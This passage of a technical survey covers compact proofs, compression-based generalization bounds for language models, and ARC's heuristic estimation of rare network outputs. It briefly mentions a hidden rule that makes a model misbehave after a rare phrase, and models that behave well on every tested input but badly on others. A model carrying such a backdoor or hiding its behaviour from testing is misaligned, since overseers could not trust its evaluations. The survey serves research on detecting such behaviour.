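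That answer reveals a weakness in the measure, which is that a bound depends on both parts at once. With the low-rank direct path, the bound was 63.3% for one way of handling the remainder and 0.0003% for another, although the model and the account of how it finds the largest number were the same. A bad bound can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that the noise is hard to bound or that nobody has found the right proof technique. Gross makes a similar point about the attention scores. Replacing them with their rank-one part probably improves the model, so the explanation is excellent by ordinary standards, but the proof still has to account for the rest.

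Proof length also doesn't consistently reflect insight. The step from brute force to the cubic proof shortens the proof by far the most, and Gross says it requires knowing only that the model finds its answer by attending to a single number. The proof doesn't use the fact that this number is the largest. Explaining how the head picks out larger numbers shortens the proof by at most another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by at least 25 percentage points. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to any new kind of insight into the models.

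Still, a short proof with a tight bound is hard to find without understanding the model. Gross calls the search for reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete". The results for the model that finds the largest of four numbers support this, since every proof strategy that ignored the model's structure either needed a great deal of computation or gave a nearly vacuous bound. A good bound is therefore strong evidence for the explanation used to prove it, though a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation.

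Even a vacuous proof can be useful if it shows where the explanation falls short. The crosscoder paper used the size of its interaction errors to group features. Given a few members of a group, a language model could pick out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The errors evidently reflect something about how the model being studied works, whether or not they yield a useful bound.

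Filan's last suggestion is to compute a random sample of the entries in a product of matrices and infer that the rest are probably small, which gives up certainty about the noise but avoids having to bound every entry. Gross likes the idea and had been looking for someone to work on it, but started with proofs because the theory behind them is more solid. One difficulty is that different paths through a network share matrices, so errors in the samples may not be independent. Sampling could also miss a rare large entry. If one of the 4,096 entries in the attention-score table were dangerously large, checking 50 at random would miss it 99% of the time.

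One can also prove what is provable about the regular parts of a model and estimate the effect of the noise. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents the organization's research as a related attempt to combine interpretability with verification, using mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones.

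## Generalization bounds from compressibility

Gross and colleagues could prove an average accuracy because they knew every possible input and how often each one occurs. Nobody has such a description of photographs or web text, so people work from a sample, the training data. A trained model usually does better on that sample than on new data from the same source, and the difference is called the generalization gap. The gap can be large because a model with enough weights can memorize its training examples.

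A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The bounds that work best on large networks rule out memorization by showing that the model, or a compressed copy of it, can be encoded in few bits.

### The description-length bound

Take a classifier whose error is the share of examples it gets wrong, and n training examples drawn independently from one source. The proof has four steps:

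1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each possible model its own string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If a model's string has C bits, give the model a weight of 2^−C. For any code of this kind, the weights sum to at most 1.
2. For a single model chosen without looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality says that the error on new data exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²).
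3. Training picks a model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all models at once. Allow each model a failure probability of δ · 2^−C. Together these add up to at most δ.
4. Solve exp(−2nt²) = δ · 2^−C for t.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every model then satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Suppose n is 10 million and δ is 0.05. A model with a code of 1 million bits has a penalty of √(693,150 / 20,000,000), or about 0.19. If its training error is 5%, the bound on its error on new data is about 24%. A model with a billion 16-bit weights, stored uncompressed, has a penalty of about 23.5, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Even with no training errors, the bound drops below 1 only if the code has fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

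The code can be any description from which the model can be rebuilt, even one that doesn't list the weights. Anything fixed in advance, such as the architecture or a random seed, adds nothing to the code's length.

### Why earlier bounds were vacuous

Older theory measured the flexibility of a whole class of networks. The VC dimension, for instance, is the largest number of examples that networks of a given architecture can label in every possible way. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that such measures often give vacuous bounds for modern networks, which have a very large number of weights.

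Networks can fit training data with random labels. With ten classes, a network trained this way makes no training errors but gets 90% of new examples wrong. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error is the same for this network as for one that fits correct labels, so it can't be below 90% for either.

Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the trained weights, not their number. They are usually vacuous too, because many rely on the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is as loose here as it is for Lipschitz bounds.

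In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy computed a non-vacuous bound for a network with many more weights than training examples. They used PAC-Bayes (PAC means "probably approximately correct"), which bounds the average error of networks whose weights are drawn at random from some distribution. The bound includes a penalty for how far this distribution departs from a prior distribution fixed before seeing the data. A weight that can lie anywhere in a sixteenth of the range the prior allows adds only 4 bits to the penalty, however many decimal places its trained value has. Dziugaite and Roy searched for the distribution with the lowest bound, so their guarantee covers networks drawn from that distribution, not the network they started from.

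Later researchers applied code lengths to single networks. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), the idea behind this work is that a model should generalize well if one can shorten its code by dropping or rounding weights without hurting its performance.

### The argument against uniform convergence

All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning they limit the generalization gap for every model in some set at once. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter argued that this approach may be unable to explain why networks generalize, even if the set contains only models that training produces.

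In a simplified version of their example, each input has a weak signal that reveals its class, plus random noise in a huge number of dimensions. Training leaves the signal in the weights, along with a trace of each training example's noise. A positive score means a right answer, and the signal adds 0.5 to every score. The trace adds about 1 for a training example but almost nothing for a new one, because the new example's noise is nearly at right angles to the trace. The scores are therefore about 1.5 on training examples and 0.5 on new ones, and the classifier is almost always right on both.

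Reversing the noise in every training example gives a dataset that was just as likely to occur as the original. On this dataset, the trace contributes −1 and the scores are about −0.5, so the classifier gets every example wrong, although its true error is close to 0. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly all datasets and all models in the set, including this dataset and classifier, so the bound can't be much below 1.

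The description-length bound has the same problem. Its proof also limits how far the error on a sample can exceed the true error, so any code fixed in advance typically needs nearly 3 bits per training example to describe this classifier. But a copy without the noise trace has a short code and works at least as well on new data. One way to avoid the problem is therefore to bound the error of a compressed copy, as most bounds for language models do.

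### From documents to tokens

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2024) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on each other, so the paper treats each document as one example and uses the model's average loss per token in place of the error.

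This loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and it has no maximum. To limit it, they mixed the model's prediction with a uniform guess over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

p = (1 − α) · p_model + α/V.

The loss then lies in a range of width Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), and Δ multiplies the square-root term in the bound. For GPT-2's vocabulary and α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits, while the mixing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits per token.

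There are far fewer documents than weights, so the code also had to be very short. Their method, SubLoRA, restricts the weights from the start of training to the form

θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw),

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a fairly short vector. The LoRA function turns Pw into pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is the change to one of the model's large weight matrices. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the code mainly has to contain w, with its entries rounded to a few levels.

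The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, in bits per token. Random guessing gives 15.62.

| Training method | Bound | Actual loss on new documents |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The bound for SubLoRA is only 1.6 bits above the actual loss, but compression more than doubles that loss, and the compressed model often writes ungrammatical text. The bound is informative about the compressed model but provides very little information about an ordinary GPT-2.

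*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) treats each token as a data point. This raises the sample size n to 9 billion for the web text used with GPT-2 and to 1.2 trillion for the larger Amber dataset. Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, makes this possible. The paper applies it to the difference between each token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text. This difference has an expected value of zero by definition, even though the tokens depend on each other.

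However, the resulting guarantee is narrower, because it bounds the average loss only when the contexts are the ones in the data and the next token is redrawn. It doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues respond that most contexts allow many continuations, so memorizing the one that occurred is not enough for a low loss. They also found a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of the bounded quantity and accuracy on other tasks, but they measured it on only four sizes of GPT-2.

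With so many data points, rounding the weights of ordinary pretrained models was enough compression. The LLaMA models in the table have 2 bits per weight.

| Model | Bound on loss, bits per token | Random guessing | Bound on the share of wrong top predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 15.62 | 75% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 90% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 14.97 | 48% |
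| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 14.97 | 48% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 14.97 | 56% |

(The paper's main text gives 6.39 for LLaMA2-70B, but its full results list almost exactly that value for the chat version.)

These models write fluent text, and the bound for the rounded LLaMA2-7B is informative because it guarantees that the model predicts the next token correctly at least 52% of the time. The bounds get worse with size, although the larger LLaMA models have a lower training loss. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes about 140 billion bits, so with α = 0.1 the penalty is roughly 3.6 bits per token, compared with 1.1 for LLaMA2-7B. That would put the actual losses at very roughly 2.5 bits for LLaMA2-70B and 3 for LLaMA2-7B, so most of the larger model's bound is penalty.

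Lotfi and colleagues compared the bound of 7.6 on GPT-2 Small's loss with bounds for Markov chains, which predict each token from counts of short sequences. The best Markov chain had a bound of 10.5, so word-pair statistics do not explain GPT-2's result. But a version of GPT-2 that could see only the previous four tokens had a bound of 7.9, so the bound of 7.6 is little evidence that the full model uses longer contexts.

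### Compute-optimal models

The LLaMA bounds benefit from a dataset with many more tokens than the models have weights. To get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, developers need only about 20 training tokens per weight. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained at this ratio.

Let c = C ln 2 / D be the code length per training token, where D is the number of tokens. Losses here are in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Leaving out a negligible term for δ, their bound is

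loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + c ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + rounding loss,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Hoeffding's and Azuma's inequalities allow for losses that jump between the extremes of their range. If the losses vary less than that, their average is more reliable, and the largest term shrinks in proportion to c instead of √c.

For a typical model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per weight, c is about 0.1. The four added terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is 3.8 nats, while random guessing gives about 11. For the same code length, the earlier formula with α = 0.1 would add about 3 nats.

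On the open Pythia models, rounded to 4 bits per weight, the bound improved with model size. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, is excluded because it did not work after rounding. At a fixed number of bits per weight and tokens per weight, c stays the same, and so do the two largest terms. Most of the proved gap therefore did not shrink, although the paper's title suggests a shrinking gap.

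Finzi and colleagues also used the training curves to estimate how much information the models had absorbed. This amount grew only as about the square root of the number of weights, which would make the gap shrink, but the estimate does not provide an actual code for the model.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes a model through its training process instead of its weights. A student model generates candidate training texts from its own predictions, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects among the candidates so that the selected texts follow the teacher's distribution. The code records only which candidates the teacher selected. Anyone with the code can repeat the student's training and get the same model without the teacher.

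This takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. Suppose the teacher gives two possible words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the student gives them 80% and 20%. Recording a word drawn from the teacher's distribution takes about 0.52 bits on average under the student's probabilities. Recording a selection takes only about 0.05 bits, plus an overhead that becomes negligible for large batches.

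Compute-optimal models with up to a billion weights compressed to about 1 bit per weight, and to fewer bits per weight as they grew. The resulting bounds were tighter than those for 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding doesn't hurt performance. For a model with 247 million weights that predicts single characters, the generalization gap was proved to be at most 0.26 nats, while random guessing among the 96 characters has a loss of 4.56 nats. The shrinking gap is proved for the sizes tested, but extending the trend to larger models is an extrapolation.

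The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher. Writing out the code would take far too long, because the time needed to search for suitable candidates grows exponentially with the disagreement between the models. Qiu and colleagues therefore compute the code's length without producing the code, which is enough because the bound only requires that a code of this length exists.

The bound also worsens when a model memorizes its training data. Training a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens kept lowering the training loss, but the code grew, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

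### Coding only what training changed

The code can be much shorter if only a small part of the model depends on the data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, after further training on problems whose answers a program can check. The base model existed before this training, so the code only has to describe the update.

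A large update was first trained by reinforcement learning, and a tiny one was then trained to imitate it. The tiny update has 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 weight matrices, with each number rounded to one of five levels. For mathematics it takes 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, which is too small to store the answers to the 456,285 training problems. The update's code length lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 8 points, and estimating the training accuracy from a sample of problems and answers lowers it by another 3.

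In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11 percentage points of the measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's accuracy. The tiny updates kept 84–97% of the large updates' accuracy. These generalization bounds are among the most informative for any language model because they show that the improvement extends beyond the training problems.

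The proof assumes that the base model is independent of those problems. Many of them come from public collections, and the assumption fails if Qwen's original training data included any of them.

One can also keep the weights fixed and search for a better prompt. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.74, which makes the bound nearly vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* proposes using a prior under which plausible prompts take fewer bits. At 3 bits per token, the penalty would fall to 0.32.

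### What a bound on average loss leaves open

A fresh test set can give a better guarantee of a model's accuracy than a description-length bound, because the formula for the test-set guarantee has no code-length term. A description-length bound is mainly useful for explaining why good results on the training data carry over to new data.

Generalization bounds based on compressibility often apply to a compressed copy of the network, and the original may behave differently. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives bounds for image classifiers without modifying the trained network. ResNet18 has a test error of 30.2% on ImageNet, and the paper bounds this error at 57.9%. An older bound for the same network is 150%, which is vacuous.

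The guarantee also applies only to data from the same source as the sample. If users ask different kinds of questions, the bound no longer holds, and Zhu and colleagues' method then requires labelled examples from the new source. Finzi and colleagues point out that their bound for language models covers the prediction of single tokens in existing text and does not directly constrain the quality of the text a model writes.

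Rare failures hardly affect an average. With GPT-2's vocabulary and α = 0.1, the loss on one token is at most 18.9 bits. If the model makes the worst possible prediction on one token in a million, its average loss rises by about 0.00002 bits, far less than the slack in any of these bounds.

The code length gives some indication of what a model has learned. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences that followed simple formulas and on random ones. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the ability to recall the random sequences much sooner. But the bound depends only on the training loss and the code length, not on how the model computes its answers. If someone added a rule that makes a model misbehave after a rare phrase, the code would grow slightly, the training loss would barely change, and the bound would stay almost the same.

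## Estimates computed from weights without a worst-case proof

The compact proofs became loose largely because they had to allow for many small error terms all adding up in the same direction. ARC proposes assuming that such terms are unrelated until someone shows a relation between them. The result is a best guess that can be revised, not a guarantee.

### The presumption of independence

Suppose a model's right answer leads by 5 logits before counting 10,000 small unexplained terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case, they are all negative and add up to −100, which would reverse the answer.

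If the terms are unrelated and positive as often as negative, most of them cancel. The square of their sum is

(e₁ + … + eₙ)² = Σ eᵢ² + Σ eᵢeⱼ, where the last sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j.

The squares add up to 10,000 · 0.0001 = 1, and each product eᵢeⱼ averages 0, so the sum is typically about 1 in size. In general, n terms of size s can add up to ns, but if they are independent, their sum is typically about s√n in size. A lead of 5 is five standard deviations, so the small terms would outweigh it about once in 3.5 million cases.

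The general rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y when we know nothing about how X and Y are related. Mathematicians often reason this way about primes. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 below N. Accounting for known relations between the two events, such as that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises this estimate by about 30%. The result appears to agree with actual counts, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

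The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the argument gives the false conclusion a probability of 1, because its probabilities account for chance but not for overlooked relations between the numbers.

The presumption of independence also fails on the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1), with x uniform between −1 and 1. It gives the correct average output, 0.0475, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages even when the neurons are dependent. But it also implies that the output exceeds 0.5 for about 17% of inputs, when the output never exceeds 0.1. The interval bound of −0.9 to 1 is very loose but true. The 17% estimate is wrong because it ignores that both neurons receive the same x, and accounting for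 this corrects it.

### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation, in ARC's sense, is an estimate made by accounting for the structure someone has pointed out and assuming there is no more. ARC produced one for a transformer that finds the largest of several numbers, taken from the compact-proofs work. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

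The cubic proof shows that average accuracy is at least 95.3%, whereas the true accuracy could be higher or lower than the heuristic estimate. Anyone can check the proof without worrying that its writer missed something, but how much to trust the estimate depends on how thoroughly someone searched for further structure.

Without a proof length or a bound, one needs another way to grade an explanation. ARC's method, surprise accounting, uses the fact that an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise:

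total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first part counts the choices in the explanation that happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

If the model that finds the largest of four numbers guessed at random among 64 numbers, each right answer would carry 6 bits of surprise, or about 100 million bits for all 16.8 million sequences. Listing the model's 8,300 weights at 32 bits each takes only about 270,000 bits and determines every answer. A useful explanation therefore has to bring the total, its own length plus the remaining surprise, below 270,000 bits. "The head attends to the largest number and copies it" takes few bits to state, but leaves some surprise for the sequences where the model doesn't do this.

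ARC works through a smaller case in full, a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate is an OR, and one half of the circuit negates the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which explains part of the behaviour. The last explanation accounts for all of it and is also a proof. But for a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC expects no explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

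### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling, which works on any network, is the standard to beat. With 1/ε² samples, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that an algorithm that reads the weights can always do at least as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In its main form, the principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε

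- G takes at most a constant times as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs,
- G's mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, and
- G is mechanistic.

With only these conditions, π could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. A short explanation cannot contain a separate answer for every context. The second condition then compares error and variance averaged over c.

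ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally, G's estimate must never rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose G would estimate an average output of 0 from π alone. G then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ unless π includes a reason why the output is always 1. This rule is meant for models that behave well on every input anyone tries and badly on others.

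The principle requires only that G match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. If the output depends on ten bits in a random-looking way, G can do little except check the 1,024 cases, and if it has time for only half of them, it does only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

A good π is of little use if nobody can find it. A variant called "train and explain" therefore requires an algorithm that builds the explanation π from the training process as it runs, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time.

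### Passing cumulants through a random network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail ARC's method for wide MLPs with random weights. Every layer has n neurons. The task is to estimate the average of each output over inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, given a particular set of weights.

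Their method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer's activations by cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are 0 for a Gaussian distribution and measure how far a distribution departs from one. The version that stops at order 2 works like this:

1. Start with the input's mean vector μ = 0 and covariance matrix Σ = I.
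2. At a weight matrix W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a ReLU layer, treat each neuron's input as Gaussian and compute the mean and variance of its activation from one-dimensional integrals.
4. For each pair of neurons, multiply their covariance by each neuron's probability of being on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, apply the final weight matrix, and return the mean.

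For example, if the inputs to two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.1, each neuron's output after ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Each neuron is on half the time, so step 4 gives an output covariance of 0.1 · ½ · ½ = 0.025. The exact value for Gaussian inputs is about 0.0258.

Step 4 drops terms in the square and higher powers of the covariance. In a wide random network, this adds little error because the covariance of two different neurons is usually about 1/√n. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so step 3 has to compute it exactly. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related one for odd orders, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

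Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K. With K = 2, the method takes about as much computation as n samples, but its squared error shrinks like 1/n² rather than the 1/n of sampling. For higher orders, storing the cumulants compactly saves another factor of n.

Wu and colleagues prove that, at a fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some power of 1/n. The theorem bounds the method's average error over random weights, so the estimate for any single network can still be far off.

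The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers and K from 1 to 4. The true averages came from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4. The error seems to grow like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, while sampling error does not grow with depth. ARC also notes that its unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling, even where it needs fewer operations.

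The advantage is larger for rare events. In another test, each neuron in the last hidden layer output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output depended on small probabilities. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples, the method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities near 1 in 570,000. With the same compute, sampling would usually produce no such events.

### From random weights to trained ones

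None of these networks were trained. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method drops them. Wu and colleagues did train a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network, using gradient descent on the estimate itself. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

ARC plans to give the estimator advice about which cumulants to track and to update this advice at every training step. The advice might be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. Such a distribution would also compress the weights.

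The case closest to a trained network is a two-layer MLP with a very wide random first layer and a trained second layer. ARC approximates this MLP with a polynomial whose coefficients go into the explanation π. The average output then depends on an infinite sum over these coefficients, and in 2025 ARC had only partly worked out how to compute that sum efficiently.

More recent results still concern random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on problems such as random logic formulas, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random MLPs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, reports that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving the kind of structure that training produces.

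### Rare outputs of small transformers

The existing experiments on trained transformers rely on samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed transformers with one, two and four layers random tokens from eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish text. For each distribution, they estimated how often the model would rank a given token first. They chose 256 tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

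They compared four methods:

- Two forms of importance sampling search for inputs that produce the token. They draw inputs from a distribution q that makes the token more likely, and weight each success by p/q to correct for the change from the original distribution p. One changes each input position separately, and the other also allows for interactions between positions.
- Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then presumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
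- A simple baseline fits a Gaussian curve to the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit.

Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian baseline, which was barely better than always guessing the same number. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, which is sometimes infeasible. If a model computed the hash function SHA-256, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would still give a good estimate of that output's probability.

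The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of 0, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) left out this adjustment and used a score that stays finite at 0. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate their probabilities. QLD's presumption of independence can fail because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

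Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the token, replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round, so 30 rounds in which half survive give about 10^-9. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method also assumes independence in the distribution it fits to the activations.

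All these tests concern a single output token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long texts or actions.

### How an estimate can fail

Estimates computed from weights without a worst-case proof can be informative where a proof would give a vacuous bound, because the calculation doesn't have to use the worst case for every unexplained term. But a bad estimate may look just like a good one, whereas a loose proof can be recognized by its weak bound.

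Giving an estimator another valid argument can make its estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues consider a sum A + B + C in which each term is 1 or −1. With no information, the best estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that a good estimator should at least be unable to predict its own errors. That would rule out biases it could detect, but not errors from relations it hasn't been given.

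ARC defends these estimates with the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a network's behaviour is far from the estimate, there must be a structural reason. A suitable explanation can then include that reason and correct the estimate. For the estimate of how often x and x + 1 are both prime, the reason is that one of them is always even. But the principle gives no way to know when to stop searching for such reasons. Surprise accounting offers a partial test, because if the total surprise matches the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

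The reason may also be impossible to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network this way, reading its weights would reveal no more than testing it. This is why ARC wants to record structure during training, before anything can hide it.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find good explanations. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that an explanation of limited size must prioritize the most important parts of a model's behaviour, and that nobody knows how to choose them. A later reply argues that ARC's plan no longer requires this choice, because it now uses a different estimator for each computing budget.

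A counterexample to the matching sampling principle would be a kind of network for which sampling works well but no mechanistic estimator can match it, even when given the best short explanation. It would be hard to establish while "mechanistic" has no formal definition, and a failure to find an explanation doesn't prove that none exists. The "train and explain" variant could fail in more ways, because it also requires that someone can build the explanation with an amount of compute comparable to training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes a more practical test, in which understanding simple examples of structure would be a big success and continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".
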